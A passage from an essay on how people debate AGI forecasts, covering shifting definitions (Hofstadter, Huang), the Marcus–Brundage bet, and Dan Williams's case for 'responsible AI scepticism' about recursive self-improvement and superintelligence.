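Each side accuses the other of changing its standards. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought but had realised that it didn't. He had changed his standard, but he said so and gave a reason. Deep Blue had shown that a machine could play superb chess without being able to do anything else.

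Huang's changes are harder to defend. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", and noted that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. AGI can't have been achieved in March and then arrived in September unless the term's meaning changed, and his September post didn't define it.

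Alexander says that at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker has found it implausible that AI would become much more intelligent. If so, Pinker has made a series of bad forecasts, which is a different failing from changing his standard. Marcus's bet with Brundage avoids both problems. It sets out the ten tasks in writing and runs until the end of 2027, so both men will find it hard to reinterpret the result.

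### Right about the direction

The philosopher Dan Williams defends a more moderate position. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out three claims that many people who work on AI accept:

1. Within a few years, AI systems will probably automate most AI research, which will dramatically speed up progress.
2. This will quickly produce superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence will radically transform the world very soon afterwards.

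Williams recommends "responsible AI scepticism" about these claims. A responsible sceptic expects slower self-improvement, weaker and more uneven superintelligence, and more gradual social change than the claims suggest. Such a sceptic doesn't call the models stochastic parrots, deny their actual abilities or confidently predict that progress will stall. Williams says that the best sceptical arguments don't dispute the direction of change, and that none he knows of is conclusive.

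Each of the three claims depends on the ones before it, so moderate doubts about each produce greater doubt about all three. Someone who gives each claim an even chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together a probability of 12.5 per cent. That person is a sceptic, but the probability is still high enough to justify planning for what would be the largest change in history. Williams therefore thinks the possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

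This is arguably not scepticism at all. In Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, Williams expects a revolution at least as big as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. Few people would have called that view sceptical in 2020. Whether it is a retreat depends on what the person holding it used to say. Williams counts Pinker among the responsible sceptics, but if Alexander's account is right, Pinker spent years doubting the direction as well as the speed. For him the position would be a retreat, though there is no shame in giving up a view that turned out to be wrong.

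The position is ambiguous, because "direction" can mean that AI keeps getting better or that it gets better at an ever faster rate. In the simple model of software progress described earlier, the runaway and slowing cases differ only modestly in the first year, but progress explodes in the first case and keeps slowing down in the second. A sceptic can accept that AI will keep improving and still deny the most important belief of the "crazy AI people", that improvement will keep accelerating.

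I think the position is stable as long as its defenders keep those two claims apart and say what would change their minds. Narayanan, whom Williams also counts as a responsible sceptic, has said that a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement would undermine his forecast of slow change. A reasonable test of doubts about speed would be whether a company reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.
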